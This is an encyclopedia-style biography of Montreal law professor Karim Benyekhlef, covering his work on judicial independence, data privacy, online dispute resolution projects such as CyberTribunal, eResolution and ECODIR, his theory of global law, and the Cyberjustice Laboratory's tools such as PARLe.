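# Karim Benyekhlef: law professor and founder of the Cyberjustice Laboratory in Montreal

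## Legal training, university posts and honours

Karim Benyekhlef is a law professor at the Université de Montréal and the director of its Cyberjustice Laboratory, which he founded in 2010 to study and build technology for courts and people with legal problems. He also holds the Lexum Chair, the university's research chair in legal information, and has held an international chair in artificial intelligence and law at Université Côte d'Azur in France since December 2025. According to the laboratory's official biography, *Karim Benyekhlef*, he teaches and researches constitutional law, international law, information technology law, legal theory and the history of law.

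Cyberjustice is the use of digital technology to resolve disputes, in or out of court, and the study of its effects. Its supporters usually defend it as a means of access to justice, meaning people's practical ability to learn their rights and resolve a dispute at a bearable cost and delay. Benyekhlef's first book, written several years before his first online projects, was about judicial independence, the constitutional protection of judges and courts from pressure by government or others. A minister who could dismiss a judge, cut the judge's salary or choose which judge hears a case would have power over the result.

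### Education and legal practice

Benyekhlef has a master's degree in law (LL.M.) from the Université de Montréal. *Vie privée sans frontières* (Laperrière, Côté and colleagues, 1991), a study of personal data leaving Canada that he co-wrote for the federal Department of Justice, lists the degree after his name on the title page. His master's thesis, which André Morel supervised, was published in 1988 as *Les garanties constitutionnelles relatives à l'indépendance du pouvoir judiciaire au Canada*, according to Patrice Garant's review of the book (1989). The Laboratory's biography does not list his degrees, including the first law degree he would have needed to join the Québec Bar in 1985.

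It is unclear whether Benyekhlef has a doctorate. The 1991 title page lists doctorates for three of his four co-authors but only an LL.M. for Benyekhlef, then an assistant professor, so he had probably not completed one by then. Neither the Lexum Chair's *Chair Holder* nor the OECD's *Karim Benyekhlef*, a 2025 speaker's biography, mentions one. His book on privacy and international data exchanges, published a year or two after the 1991 study, is long enough that it may have begun as a doctoral thesis, but this is unconfirmed, and the Lexum Chair's *Publications* lists it simply as a book.

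After joining the Bar, Benyekhlef worked as a lawyer in the federal Department of Justice from 1986 to 1989. His book on the courts' independence from government appeared during this period.

### The 1988 book on judicial independence

Canada adopted its Charter of Rights and Freedoms in 1982. Section 11(d) gives anyone charged with an offence the right to a fair and public hearing before an independent and impartial tribunal. Litigants soon used it to challenge the standing of provincial courts, municipal courts and administrative tribunals. The Supreme Court then issued two judgments, *Valente* in 1985 and *Beauregard* in 1986.

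Benyekhlef argued that section 11(d) strengthens judicial independence but protects it only in part, so the principle lacks the constitutional basis it would need to work in practice. Section 11(d) covers criminal and penal cases, while sections 96 to 100 of the Constitution Act, 1867 mainly protect the superior courts. A lower court hearing an ordinary civil dispute falls outside both.

The book has three chapters. Benyekhlef first traced the principle of judicial independence through British constitutional history before Confederation and through the effects of federalism on the courts. He then distinguished the independence of the individual judge from that of the court as an institution. Under the first he covered appointment, tenure, financial security, impartiality, immunity and freedom from pressure by other judges, and under the second the separation of powers, administrative independence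 and the removal of judges. The last chapter covers how far the principle extends. He also drew at length on American and European Community law.

Garant, who taught at Université Laval, had read nothing more complete on the subject, at least in French, since the classic writings of Lederman and Strayer, but he disagreed with Benyekhlef's conclusion. He supplemented the two sets of provisions with section 7 of the Charter, which requires fundamental justice wherever life, liberty or security is at stake, and with the federal character of the constitution. He ranked *Beauregard* above all of these. In that case, Chief Justice Dickson had described judicial independence as a principle with deep roots and continuing vitality. Garant thought the courts had everything they needed to complete the legal framework and could fill any gap with a little imagination. He called Benyekhlef's view pessimistic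 but conceded that others would call it realistic.

The two men largely agreed on what the texts contained, but disagreed on whether a guarantee is real if it depends on future judges' willingness to extend it. The Supreme Court later moved toward Garant's position on the reach of the principle. In a 1997 reference (a government's request for the court's legal opinion) on judges' pay, it treated judicial independence as an unwritten constitutional principle that extends to all courts.

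In *Valente*, the Court had named three essential conditions of judicial independence: security of tenure, financial security, and the court's control over administrative matters that bear directly on judging. It then asked whether a reasonable person would perceive the tribunal as independent. Benyekhlef thought this test was muddled, and said so in a mid-1990s article, *L'indépendance institutionnelle du pouvoir judiciaire*. He reasoned that a judge either has security of tenure or doesn't, whatever an imaginary observer perceives. Like the law professor Gilles Pépin, he suspected that the reasonable person was really the judge deciding the case.

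Benyekhlef also criticized *Lippé* (1991), a case about Québec municipal judges who also practised law. The Court held that a tribunal's structure, and not only an individual judge's attitude, could create a reasonable fear of bias. It found that the judges' outside practice did create such a fear, but that their oath, immunity, code of ethics and conflict-of-interest rules were sufficient safeguards. Benyekhlef asked why a fully informed observer would not have known about those safeguards from the start. He thought the Court could have decided the case on independence but preferred to discuss impartiality because independence raises awkward questions about the structure of the state.

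In the same article, Benyekhlef rejected the idea that democracy comes down to majority vote. He described courts as one of several centres of power, alongside legislatures, unions, the media and others. On this view, a court that strikes down a statute is doing its democratic job. He said that section 33 of the Charter, which lets legislatures override certain rights, should reassure anyone worried about unelected judges gaining too much power. He also wanted judges to have more freedom to explain their decisions in public, and found it odd that courts cited independence as a reason to keep them quiet.

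### Who should run the courts

In *Valente*, the Supreme Court held that judicial independence requires judges to control the assignment of judges to cases, the court's sittings and lists, the allocation of courtrooms and the direction of the staff who do this work. It did not require them to control the rest of a court's administration, for which Benyekhlef's examples were secretaries, clerks, buildings, libraries and computers. He found the Court's caution understandable, since the Supreme Court itself would probably have failed a stricter standard.

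Benyekhlef was a consultant to the Canadian Judicial Council, the body of senior judges that oversees federally appointed judges. With Fabien Gélinas, Robert Hann, Lorne Sossin and Carl Baar, he wrote the council's *Modèles d'administration des tribunaux judiciaires* (2006). The consultants held two rounds of more than 60 interviews each, with chief justices, deputy ministers and others, and compared the Canadian system with foreign ones. In every province, the courts were still a division of the attorney general's ministry. The consultants found that courts lacked stable funding and discretion over their own spending, which made long-term planning difficult. They also found that court administrators often answered to both the government and the judges.

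They compared seven models, from full executive control to full judicial control, and recommended one they called limited autonomy with a commission. Under it, the legislature sets an overall budget and the judiciary manages the main areas of administration within it. A chief executive who reports to the chief justice runs the daily work. An independent commission helps prevent and settle disputes over the size of the budget, so that the government cannot use its control of money arbitrarily. The Council's subcommittee endorsed this model as the best way to depoliticise relations between the judiciary and the other branches as far as possible, which the Supreme Court had called a constitutional imperative in the pay reference.

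Judges had commissioned the study that made the recommendation, and the Council already believed that executive control hindered independence. The interviews somewhat reduce the concern about bias, because some government officials shared the judges' worries. The consultants also pointed to Australia, which had drawn on a 1981 Canadian report by Jules Deschênes to give its courts more autonomy. They judged that Australia's courts had become much more efficient as a result, while Canada had fallen behind. Benyekhlef wrote a second study for the Council, comparing court administration systems, with Nicolas Vermeys and Cléa Iavarone-Turcotte. The Cyberjustice Laboratory's *Publications Karim Benyekhlef* dates it to July 2011.

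### The book on privacy and international data exchanges

Benyekhlef's other early subject was personal information that crosses borders. The Lexum Chair dates his main book on it, *La protection de la vie privée dans les échanges internationaux d'informations*, to 1993, while a review by Pierrôt Péladeau (1994) gives 1992 and a length of 475 pages. Benyekhlef began with the right to privacy in Québec, Canadian and American law and concluded that this right alone could not deal with every question about handling personal data. He then examined the principles common to national data protection laws and international agreements, and the choice between legislation and self-regulation by business.

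One of the harder problems was which country's law should apply when a person in one country wants to see or correct a file in another. Benyekhlef chose the law of the place where the holder of the file is established. Applying the law of the place where the person lives would oblige a company with customers across North America to adapt its files to the law of every state and province. Péladeau found this persuasive but showed that Benyekhlef was wrong to assume that data could only be collected in the person's own country. Hotels and airlines collect data on foreign travellers, and many records do not come from the person at all. For example, a supervisor in Halifax, a personnel office in Montréal and an accounts department in Toronto may all contribute to a company's file on an employee in Nova Scotia.

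The international agreements centre on equivalence, which means that a country allows personal data to leave for another country if the second country's law gives substantially the same protection. American critics had long called such rules disguised protectionism. Benyekhlef answered that governments had developed data protection to keep information moving, and Péladeau thought he had refuted the charge. Péladeau's main objection was that the book had no clear model of how organisations gather and use information, which led Benyekhlef to misread North American law on sensitive data such as race or religion. That law mostly prohibited using such data to discriminate, whereas European law restricted its collection. The book's discussion of self-regulation dated quickly because Québec passed a privacy law for the private sector in 1993, although Benyekhlef had warned that legislation was close.

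He continued this work for the Department of Justice with a 1994 study of personal data protection in the American financial sector.

### University posts and the Lexum Chair

Benyekhlef joined the Faculty of Law in 1989 and was seconded the following year to the Centre de recherche en droit public (CRDP), the faculty's public law research centre. From 2006 to 2014 he directed the CRDP and led the Regroupement stratégique Droit, changements et gouvernance, a network of some 50 researchers on law, social change and governance. He was also scientific director of CÉRIUM, the university's centre for international studies, from 2009 to 2012. He founded the Laboratory in 2010, while holding all three posts. Outside the university, he helped develop good governance programmes for African and Caribbean countries through the United Nations, the European Commission and Canada's international development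 agency.

Benyekhlef received the Lexum Chair in November 2014, the same year he left his post as director of the CRDP. The chair continues the work of the university's LexUM laboratory, which Daniel Poulin led. The laboratory began posting Supreme Court of Canada judgments online in 1994 (Canadian Lawyer, 2014). In 1999, LexUM and the Federation of Law Societies of Canada started CanLII, a website that gives the public access to Canadian legislation and case law. The laboratory became a private company, Lexum, in 2010.

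Poulin retired from teaching in 2014. On 11 November the university's executive committee gave the existing chair the Lexum name, and four days later the Cyberjustice Laboratory's *News* announced that the committee had appointed Benyekhlef to it. According to Lexum, the chair had a fund of more than $2.5 million from nearly twenty years of Lexum's activities, and its purpose was research on access to legal information, law and justice and on information technology in the legal world. The Lexum Chair's *Équipe* page still lists Benyekhlef, beside a lecture programme for 2025–2026.

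### Honours and visiting chairs

The Québec Bar named Benyekhlef *Advocatus Emeritus* in 2016, one of 18 lawyers to receive the title that year. The Bar limits the title to 2% of its members and awards it for professional excellence, a lasting contribution to the profession and a reputation beyond it. *Avocats émérites 2016* (Barreau du Québec, 2016), the booklet for the ceremony on 2 November, cites his publications on technology law and cyberjustice, his online law journal *Lex Electronica* and his platforms for settling disputes online. Benyekhlef said he took the award as encouragement for his team as well as himself.

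He held the Alexandre Koyré Excellence Research Chair in 2019–2020. He now holds a visiting international chair at 3IA Côte d'Azur, an artificial intelligence institute, where he works with Marina Teller and her research group DL4T. The Laboratory described the programme in *Prof. Karim Benyekhlef appointed holder of the 3IA International Chair of Excellence* as covering chatbots that help people understand the law, methods of regulating AI, and virtual and augmented reality in the justice system.

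The end date of the chair is uncertain. In December 2025, Université Côte d'Azur's *Karim Benyekhlef, Professeur invité dans le cadre d'une Chaire internationale 3IA* (2025) gave the term as 5 December 2025 to 30 June 2027. In a notice of April 2026, the university changed the end date to 30 June 2026 but still stated that he would spend several weeks there in 2026 and 2027. The Laboratory also gives 2025–2027, so the 2026 date is probably a mistake.

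## Early online dispute resolution and the theory of law beyond the state

In 1995 Benyekhlef founded *Lex Electronica*, an online law journal. The Cyberjustice Laboratory calls it the first French-language online law journal and, in an older biography of him, one of the first in any language. Both claims come only from official biographies. The journal reached its tenth volume in 2005, which is consistent with a 1995 start.

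A year later he turned to online dispute resolution (ODR), in which negotiation, mediation or decision-making takes place through a website or software instead of in person. He worked on three such projects in succession: CyberTribunal, eResolution and ECODIR.

### CyberTribunal

The CRDP launched CyberTribunal in September 1996 as a research project, which Benyekhlef directed with his colleague Pierre Trudel as collaborator. It handled disputes that arose on the internet, particularly between consumers and online sellers, in French and English. Because it was not a court, both sides had to agree to use it, either in an earlier contract or after the dispute began.

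Its founders believed that national law, which depends on territory, would be unable to handle many online disputes, and that no authority could claim a monopoly on making rules for the internet. Most lawyers at the time could not imagine settling a dispute without bringing the parties together. Canadian Lawyer's *The new frontier* described many as appalled, and hinted that this was partly because clients might settle without paying a lawyer.

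A party first filled in an encrypted form with the facts of the dispute and the solution they wanted. The secretariat then assigned a mediator, who contacted the other side and often had to persuade them to take part. If they agreed, the mediation took place on a secure site. Arbitration followed more formal rules, which the designers adapted from international commercial arbitration and built into the software so that the parties would not have to read them all.

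Benyekhlef and Gélinas report in *Online Dispute Resolution*, the 2005 English text of their 2003 book, that CyberTribunal helped resolve over a hundred disputes. They credit mediation with the successes and do not say how many disputes were arbitrated. The project ended in December 1999, when its main architects moved on to eResolution.

The Virtual Magistrate, an American arbitration service, opened in March 1996, six months before CyberTribunal, so Benyekhlef's official biographies are wrong to say that he initiated the first ODR projects. The Virtual Magistrate used email to handle complaints about defamatory, fraudulent or otherwise illegal messages and files. It charged $10, aimed to decide within 72 hours, and issued only one decision. Ethan Katsh and Janet Rifkin's Online Ombuds Office at the University of Massachusetts also began mediating internet disputes in 1996.

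Benyekhlef and Gélinas describe both American projects, the Virtual Magistrate and the Online Ombuds Office, in their book. Their narrower claim, that CyberTribunal was the first experiment to combine mediation with arbitration, is more plausible because the Virtual Magistrate only arbitrated and the Online Ombuds Office only mediated. Slaw's *About Karim Benyekhlef and Nicolas Vermeys* dates CyberTribunal's launch to 1998, so the working site may have opened well after the project began. National Magazine's *Online resolution can help shape justice reform* overstated the CRDP's role by crediting it with largely developing the concept of ODR.

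### eResolution and the cello.com case

A domain name is a website's address, such as cello.com. Registrars sell these names to whoever asks first, without checking whether someone else owns a matching trademark. In October 1999 ICANN, the organisation that coordinates the domain name system, adopted the Uniform Domain Name Dispute Resolution Policy (UDRP) to resolve the resulting disputes. Registrars of .com, .net and .org names must include the policy in their contracts, so everyone who registers such a name agrees to it in advance. This solved CyberTribunal's problem of getting the other side to take part. It also made enforcement easy, since the registrar cancels or transfers the name.

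In July 1999 Benyekhlef joined Katsh, Rifkin and two other American professors, Michael Froomkin and David Post, to prevent the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO) from becoming the only provider of these decisions. A private company, in which Benyekhlef and Gélinas took part, adapted the CyberTribunal software to the new policy. ICANN accredited the company on 1 January 2000 and listed its early cases under the name Disputes.org/eResolution Consortium. Complainants paid a fee for each case, and a decision by one panelist under the UDRP cost around US$1,250.

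The dispute over cello.com shows how the procedure worked. Lawrence Storey, a Californian, registered the name in 1997 along with other musical-instrument names. Cello Holdings, which owned the trademark "Cello" for audio equipment, sued him the same year but dropped the case shortly before trial in August 2000. The judge dismissed it "with prejudice", which normally prevents a party from bringing the same claim again. In September, Storey's lawyers offered to sell the name to a company affiliated with Cello. The rest of the history appears in *Storey v. Cello Holdings* (2003), a judgment of the US Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit.

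Cello filed a complaint with eResolution on 10 October 2000. Complainants used an online form to choose one panelist or three, pay the fee, attach evidence and request either transfer or cancellation of the domain name. ICANN's rules also required a paper copy. To win, Cello had to show that the name was identical or confusingly similar to its trademark, that Storey had no right or legitimate interest in it, and that he had registered it and was using it in bad faith.

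eResolution's clerks checked each complaint and gave the other side 20 days to respond. Storey answered that the end of the lawsuit barred the complaint, and that it had no merit in any case. The clerk then had five days to appoint a panelist, who normally had 14 days to decide on the documents alone, without a hearing. On 21 December the panelist, Richard Faulkner of Dallas, ordered the transfer. According to Bonisteel (2002), a news report on the later lawsuit, Faulkner believed that the two sides had settled their first case on acceptable terms. They had not reached a settlement.

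The decision took 72 days, longer than the 45 to 60 days that Benyekhlef and Gélinas give as the usual time. The UDRP gives the loser ten business days to go to court, and Storey sued the day before the transfer was due. In January 2002 Judge Denny Chin ruled in his favour and ordered Cello and its lawyers to pay $18,000 in legal fees. The appeal court set aside both orders in October 2003. It held that a court hearing such a suit decides for itself whether the registrant's use of the name is lawful, rather than reviewing the panelist's decision. Cello could still rely on what Storey had done since the first lawsuit.

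eResolution handled over 500 cases from around 60 countries before it closed on 30 November 2001. Its share of the market was small, and the reason became the subject of a dispute about the fairness of the whole system.

### Letting the complainant choose the forum

Under the UDRP, the complainant chooses which accredited provider handles the case. In *Fair.com?*, Michael Geist (2001), a law professor at the University of Ottawa, examined all 3,094 decisions up to 7 July 2001 to see whether this choice favoured trademark owners. He compared the providers' results and how they assigned cases to panelists. The following year he added newer decisions and separated contested cases from those in which the registrant never responded.

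| Provider | Complainant wins, to July 2001 | Share of cases, to July 2001 | Wins with no response, to February 2002 | Wins in contested cases, to February 2002 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WIPO | 82.2% | 58% | 92% | 70% |
| National Arbitration Forum | 82.9% | 34% | 98% | 69% |
| eResolution | 63.4% | 7% | 79% | 50% |

Geist (2001) also found, in *ICANN domain name dispute process appears biased*, that complainants won 83% of cases decided by one panelist, compared with 60% of those decided by three. The provider alone picks a single panelist, while the parties largely determine who sits on a panel of three.

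Critics replied that the differences came from unanswered complaints, which trademark owners naturally win, so complainants will have a high win rate at a provider with many such cases. Geist (2002), in *Domain dispute bias goes from bad to worse*, tested this on 4,332 decisions. Registrants had failed to respond in 54% of them, but eResolution's complainants still won much less often in the contested cases. The International Trademark Association published a further rebuttal in May 2002, defending the UDRP as effective. Benyekhlef and Gélinas thought Geist had answered it convincingly, although they had been involved in eResolution, which had lost business.

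The win rates alone do not prove bias. Complainants chose their providers, so the providers may have received cases of different strength. eResolution may also have been too generous to registrants, but Benyekhlef and Gélinas thought its panelists followed the policy's text more closely. Geist's figures on case assignment are harder to explain without bias. The National Arbitration Forum gave 53% of its single-panelist cases to six panelists, who ruled for the complainant 94% of the time.

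Whatever the panelists' motives, the system gave providers a reason to favour complainants. IT World Canada's *Web address dispute mechanism biased* summarised Geist's argument that complainants mainly want to win, so a record of favourable decisions attracts more cases and more fees. Under the UDRP, a provider that depended on complainants for its income controlled the assignment of cases, whereas *Valente* requires judges to control it in Canadian courts.

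Geist blamed eResolution's bankruptcy on its inability to compete with providers that favoured complainants. This is probably part of the explanation, but many other ODR companies closed or changed their business in the same period. Benyekhlef and Gélinas proposed that both parties choose the provider, with a third party or a random draw deciding if they disagreed. Rob Hall, who ran a domain registration company, suggested to IT World Canada that the complainant name three or four providers and the respondent pick one. Cases remained concentrated, and Geist (2010), in *Study on NAF Domain Name Dispute Resolution Finds Disproportionate Panelist Allocation*, reported Zak Muscovitch's finding that one panelist had handled nearly 10% of the National Arbitration Forum's almost 10,000 cases.

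### ECODIR

ECODIR, short for Electronic Consumer Dispute Resolution, was sponsored by the European Commission and, like CyberTribunal before it, handled disputes between consumers and online sellers. The CRDP worked with the University of Namur, University College Dublin and the CNRS, France's national research organisation, while eResolution built the software. The biographies date the project to 2000, but the platform opened in October 2001, weeks before eResolution closed.

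The service was free and voluntary. A consumer opened an account, ticked boxes describing the problem and proposed a solution. The seller had seven days to respond, and could accept the proposal, reject it or make a counter-offer. If they had not settled within 18 days of the first party opening an account, or if one of them wanted help sooner, they could ask for a mediator. After 15 days of unsuccessful mediation, the mediator had four days to write a recommendation with reasons, and the parties had seven days to accept it. The recommendation was binding only if they agreed that it should be. Thirty days after a settlement, the secretariat checked that both sides had carried it out.

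Benyekhlef and Gélinas give no case numbers for ECODIR, so it is hard to judge how many people used it. The service has since closed, though the Laboratory's biography still described it as running in 2019. The date and cause of its closure are unclear, but funding was an obvious weakness because users paid nothing. Benyekhlef and Gélinas doubted that a free consumer service could last without a serious public commitment. According to the Cyberjustice Laboratory's *Publicly Funded Consumer ODR Is Now a Reality in Quebec*, ECODIR was the most direct model for the Laboratory's later platform, PARLe.

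### The 2003 book on online dispute resolution

Benyekhlef and Gélinas drew on all three projects in *Le règlement en ligne des conflits*. They argued that courts had become too slow and expensive for many people, and proposed moving negotiation, mediation and arbitration online and automating parts of the court process. They thought a serious online service needed software that follows the procedure from start to finish, permanent technical support, and mediators or arbitrators with recognised expertise.

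They estimated that ODR cost 35–60% less than courts or traditional alternatives and took an average of four months instead of 18 to 36. The figures are their own, and they do not explain how they chose the cases for comparison. They also listed weaknesses, including the difficulty of serving people with poor literacy, the need to check the parties' identities and the risk of frivolous complaints.

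In their introduction, Benyekhlef and Gélinas accepted that lawyers who disliked the idea of absent parties had a practical concern about cross-examination, but thought that ritual explained much of the resistance. Courtrooms and formal language give judgments some of their authority, and in medieval Europe judges often sat in churches. Benyekhlef and Gélinas concluded that online justice would have to adapt these rituals or invent new ones.

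The most successful service Benyekhlef and Gélinas described was SquareTrade, an American company with an exclusive contract with the auction site eBay. It had resolved over a million disputes by 2005. Most of its users settled through structured online forms before a mediator became involved. Benyekhlef and Gélinas admired the service's simplicity but regretted that it could not end in a binding decision.

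The book also shows a change in their view of the state. eResolution had argued in a submission, *Alternative Dispute Resolution for Consumer Transactions in the Borderless Online Marketplace*, that state courts did not meet the needs of the internet and that independence from public authorities was an advantage. By 2005 Benyekhlef and Gélinas thought that the market for online trust services had never really succeeded and that more public intervention was inevitable.

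### *Une possible histoire de la norme*

In *Une possible histoire de la norme* ("a possible history of the norm", 2008), Benyekhlef asks how globalisation affects a state's ability to make law. According to the Lexum Chair, the first edition is 934 pages long and won the Prix de la Fondation du Barreau du Québec in 2009.

Diawara (2016) explains in *Karim Benyekhlef, Une possible histoire de la norme* that Benyekhlef chose the word "norm" because it covers more than "law". A norm expresses someone's will as a command, whether or not a legislature made it. Statutes, technical standards and company codes of conduct are all norms. The wider term also lets him compare periods in which the state had very different roles.

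Benyekhlef calls the law that universities teach and courts apply today "modern". In this model, only the state makes law, and rules form a pyramid in which each rule draws its validity from a higher one. Benyekhlef argues that this model no longer describes how rules work, mainly citing human rights and international trade. A state that wants to belong to the international community or trade with others has to accept limits on the laws it can pass.

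He then looks back to the Middle Ages, when merchants' customs and royal law coexisted. Dufour (2008), in *Une possible histoire de la norme*, found the similarities with the present striking. In both periods, several authorities make competing rules for the same people. The comparison supports Benyekhlef's point that the state's monopoly on law developed historically and is not permanent.

Benyekhlef calls the emerging system "postmodern" law. Much of it consists of rules that private bodies make alone or together with governments. Examples include the technical standards of the International Organization for Standardization, model commercial contracts, codes of conduct for multinational companies and quality labels. He adopts legal pluralism, the view that several systems of rules can operate at once, and studies what happens when one system incorporates a rule from another.

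He considers three models for governing such a world. In the network model, the state is one participant among many, and officials, judges and legislators from different countries deal directly with each other. He acknowledges the objection that this could give power to unelected experts working in secret. In the constitutional model, a global constitution would limit those in power and protect individual rights, although international law may be too fragmented to support one.

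The cosmopolitan model is closest to what he calls "postnational" law, a term he used in a 2008 essay on cosmopolitan law as a model of global governance and again in a 2011 chapter. Under cosmopolitan law, individuals hold rights whatever their nationality or place of residence, and rules on democracy and human rights take priority over all other national or international rules.

In a 2010 chapter, Benyekhlef presented online consumer disputes as an example of postmodern law. Disputes handled through ECODIR suit the theory because a buyer and a seller in different countries could settle under rules that a group of universities had written, without first deciding which national law applied. The UDRP is an even clearer case, since a private organisation made the rules and registrars carried out the decisions. But much still depended on the state. In the cello.com litigation, an American court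 could decide the question afresh.

Benyekhlef warns against giving every private rule the same standing as state law, because in a democracy state law has a democratic origin that private rules lack. He wants lawyers to recognise other kinds of norms while keeping state law at the centre.

The second edition appeared in 2015 with a new introduction on the 2008 financial crisis and renewed rivalry between states. Benyekhlef concluded that the crisis had strengthened governments somewhat but had not stopped the move toward a global market. He thought global governance had become more urgent because regional trade blocs could lead to dangerous rivalries.

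Reviewers admired the scale of the work but disagreed with parts of it. Dufour thought Benyekhlef had treated human rights more thoroughly than economic law, and found errors in the footnotes. Diawara objected that Benyekhlef's "global" governance left out much of the developing world and would create a club of richer countries, a problem Benyekhlef acknowledged. Diawara also criticised him for defining globalisation only in liberal terms and ignoring writers who start from social criticism.

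In *Karim Benyekhlef, Une possible histoire de la norme*, Sweeney-Beaudry (2016) accepted that the older theory was inadequate but thought Benyekhlef had not explained how to rebuild it. The criticism is fair, since the book ends by assigning lawyers the task of devising a global law. Benyekhlef returned to the subject in 2016 as editor of a collective work, *Vers un droit global?* ("Towards a global law?").

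## The Cyberjustice Laboratory and the tools it builds

CyberTribunal, eResolution and ECODIR all worked outside the courts. With the Cyberjustice Laboratory, Benyekhlef turned his attention to the courts, although much of the Laboratory's software still serves people who would rather avoid court.

### Founding, funding and the experimental courtroom

The Laboratory opened at the Université de Montréal around the end of November 2010. Official biographies name Benyekhlef as its founder, but Fabien Gélinas of McGill University, his co-author on the 2003 book, had a larger part in it than they suggest. In a 2016 account published on the Laboratory's website, a British visitor credited the idea to both men. Gélinas also presented the project to McGill's graduates in the Faculty of Law's *inFocus* (2010), and his faculty housed a portable courtroom for it.

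Most of the Laboratory's funding was public. According to Canadian Lawyer's *Going Where No Justice Has Gone Before* (2011), Québec's economic development ministry and the federal department Industry Canada provided $3.2 million, and the law firm McCarthy Tétrault gave $500,000 to help run the Laboratory for five years. *How Far Are We From Fully Digital Courts?* (Michel-Adrien, 2010) quotes the National Post, which put the cost at $6 million. It is unclear why the figures differ, but Canadian Lawyer's are more useful because they show who paid.

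Most of the $3.2 million went into converting a former amphitheatre at the Faculty of Law into a 100-seat mock courtroom with an enclosed observation room for filming. Researchers use the courtroom to stage hearings and watch how people behave when, for example, documents are electronic or a witness appears on a screen. The room at McGill lets them simulate the long-distance hearings a court might hold for a remote community. They also planned to project witnesses into the courtroom as holograms.

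Gélinas explained that this required experiments because lawyers are attached to their traditions, and some researchers believe that courthouse architecture helps convince people that justice has been done. He wanted to find out which court practices are useful and which are only habits. He and Benyekhlef had raised the same question in their book on online dispute resolution, and a mock courtroom let them study it without putting a real person's case at risk.

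Benyekhlef also aimed to build free, open-source software. Courts had bought their systems piecemeal, and new systems were expensive and often incompatible with existing ones. He planned a common platform to which each court could add the modules it needed.

In April 2015 the Québec Bar gave its *Mérite Innovations* award, apparently to the Laboratory, which lists the announcement among its press coverage in *In the News*. Two years later the federal and Québec governments awarded another $2.6 million for equipment through the Canada Foundation for Innovation. The grant was for a virtual courtroom that researchers could reach online and for the use of AI on court data, according to the Laboratory's *2,6 M$ to Support Research in Cyberjustice & Artificial Intelligence* (2017).

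### Towards Cyberjustice and ACT

Two large grants from the Social Sciences and Humanities Research Council (SSHRC), a federal research funder, paid for much of the research. The first funded *Rethinking Procedural Law: Towards Cyberjustice*, which ran from 2011 to 2018 with about 30 researchers. In March 2011 the Government of Canada (2011) announced $2.5 million for Benyekhlef's team, and he said the goal was to identify the non-technical barriers to connecting the justice system online.

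The researchers formed three groups. One worked on digital courts, including the management of electronic files and evidence. Another studied why judges, lawyers and others resist new technology, and whether their reasons are economic, social, cultural or psychological. The third designed new procedures.

For the project, the Laboratory built a core program for managing cases and hearings, which it later adapted for tablets. The project also led to a collection of essays on digital technology and the courts, *eAccess to Justice* (2016), which Benyekhlef edited with Jane Bailey, Jacquelyn Burkell and Gélinas.

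The second project, Autonomy through Cyberjustice Technologies (ACT), began in 2018 and shifted the focus to AI that could prevent or resolve disputes. According to the University of Ottawa, SSHRC contributed $2.5 million and the project's partners $4.3 million for 16 research projects over six years. The university counted 45 researchers and 42 partners at the start, although other descriptions give 50 researchers. The Canada Foundation for Innovation's *Cyberjustice Laboratory* lists partners of the Laboratory including justice ministries, courts, bar associations, legal aid and education groups, and companies such as Microsoft and Thomson Reuters.

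ACT's six-year term would have ended in 2024, but it held a conference in October 2025. That year the Cyberjustice Laboratory was also recruiting doctoral and postdoctoral researchers in law and technology. The work now continues as separate projects, at least one of which has a much smaller grant.

These projects are at very different stages:

| Tool | Purpose | State in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| PARLe | Negotiation and mediation, mainly between consumers and merchants | In public use |
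| JusticeBot | Legal information for tenants and landlords | In public use |
| LLMediator | AI assistance for human mediators | Working platform, still experimental |
| MediationAgent | AI that mediates by itself | Early prototype |
| VIRAJ | Guidelines for virtual and augmented reality in court | Research and mock trials |
| SCAENA | Three-dimensional copy of the Laboratory's courtroom | Prototype |
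| Justice Simulator | AI-simulated hearings for legal training | Concept |

### PARLe

PARLe is a platform for settling small disputes online, and a descendant of ECODIR. In its general design, the parties first negotiate, a mediator helps if they cannot agree, and the case goes to a court or tribunal if mediation fails. Its best-known user is the Office de la protection du consommateur, Québec's consumer protection agency, which has offered it since 2016.

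A consumer with a complaint against a participating merchant receives an email from the agency with instructions for opening a file. The Office de la protection du consommateur's *Aide-mémoire pour soutien au consommateur* sets out the next steps. The consumer registers, describes the problem and submits the file, and the two sides then negotiate on the platform. Either side can end the negotiation by asking for a mediator, who works remotely. The service is free for both sides. The agency pays most of its mediators $225 a file and does not decide the dispute if mediation fails.

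The Office de la protection du consommateur's *Rapport annuel de gestion 2024-2025* (2025) gives the most complete annual figures. PARLe handled 2,629 files that year, 23% more than the year before, and 1,844 of them (70%) ended in an agreement. In a survey of consumers, the average settlement was worth $1,005. The agency received 29,589 complaints that year, so PARLe still reaches only a small share of consumer disputes.

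Consumers can use PARLe only against businesses that have joined it. The number of participating merchants grew from 130 in August 2024 to nearly 500 in March 2025, after an association of new-car dealers made joining a condition of its certification programme. *La facture* (2024), the Cyberjustice Laboratory's summary of a Radio-Canada consumer programme, reports that the agency gave an average settlement rate of 76%, but only 56% for cars. The dealers' arrival may therefore lower PARLe's overall rate even if the platform works as well as before.

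The Office de la protection du consommateur published newer figures in its *Étude des crédits 2026-2027* (2026). Between April 2025 and January 2026, PARLe handled 2,046 files, and one of the parties asked for a mediator in 246 of them (12%).

| Sector | Mediations | Settled | Rate | Average time for settled files |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail | 172 | 107 | 62% | 70 days |
| Vehicles | 73 | 31 | 42% | 58 days |
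| Construction and housing services | 1 | 1 | 100% | 55 days |
| All | 246 | 139 | 57% | 67 days |

The 57% covers only mediation, which handles the disputes that the parties failed to settle themselves. The previous year's 70% combined negotiation and mediation, so the lower figure does not show a decline. The times also cover different sets of disputes. *For a more accessible and innovative justice system*, an undated profile by the research funder Fonds de recherche du Québec, gives about 22 days to settle a dispute on PARLe, while the 67 days cover only mediated files and include the negotiation beforehand.

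The profile also gives a satisfaction rate of 91% and repeats the Laboratory's estimate that PARLe is twelve times more cost-efficient than traditional mediation. None of these figures measures how many disputes would have ended in agreement without the platform. Merchants who join are probably more willing to settle than those who don't. A fair test would have to compare these disputes with similar ones handled by telephone or letter.

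Other organisations have used or adapted the software. In France, the national chamber of bailiffs promoted Médicys, a mediation service adapted from PARLe, in 2015. Québec's workplace standards agency, the CNESST, ran a pilot for disputes between employees and employers. According to the Fonds de recherche du Québec, 86.3% of the parties agreed to use PARLe, and the time from a mediator's appointment to the end of the case fell by 11%.

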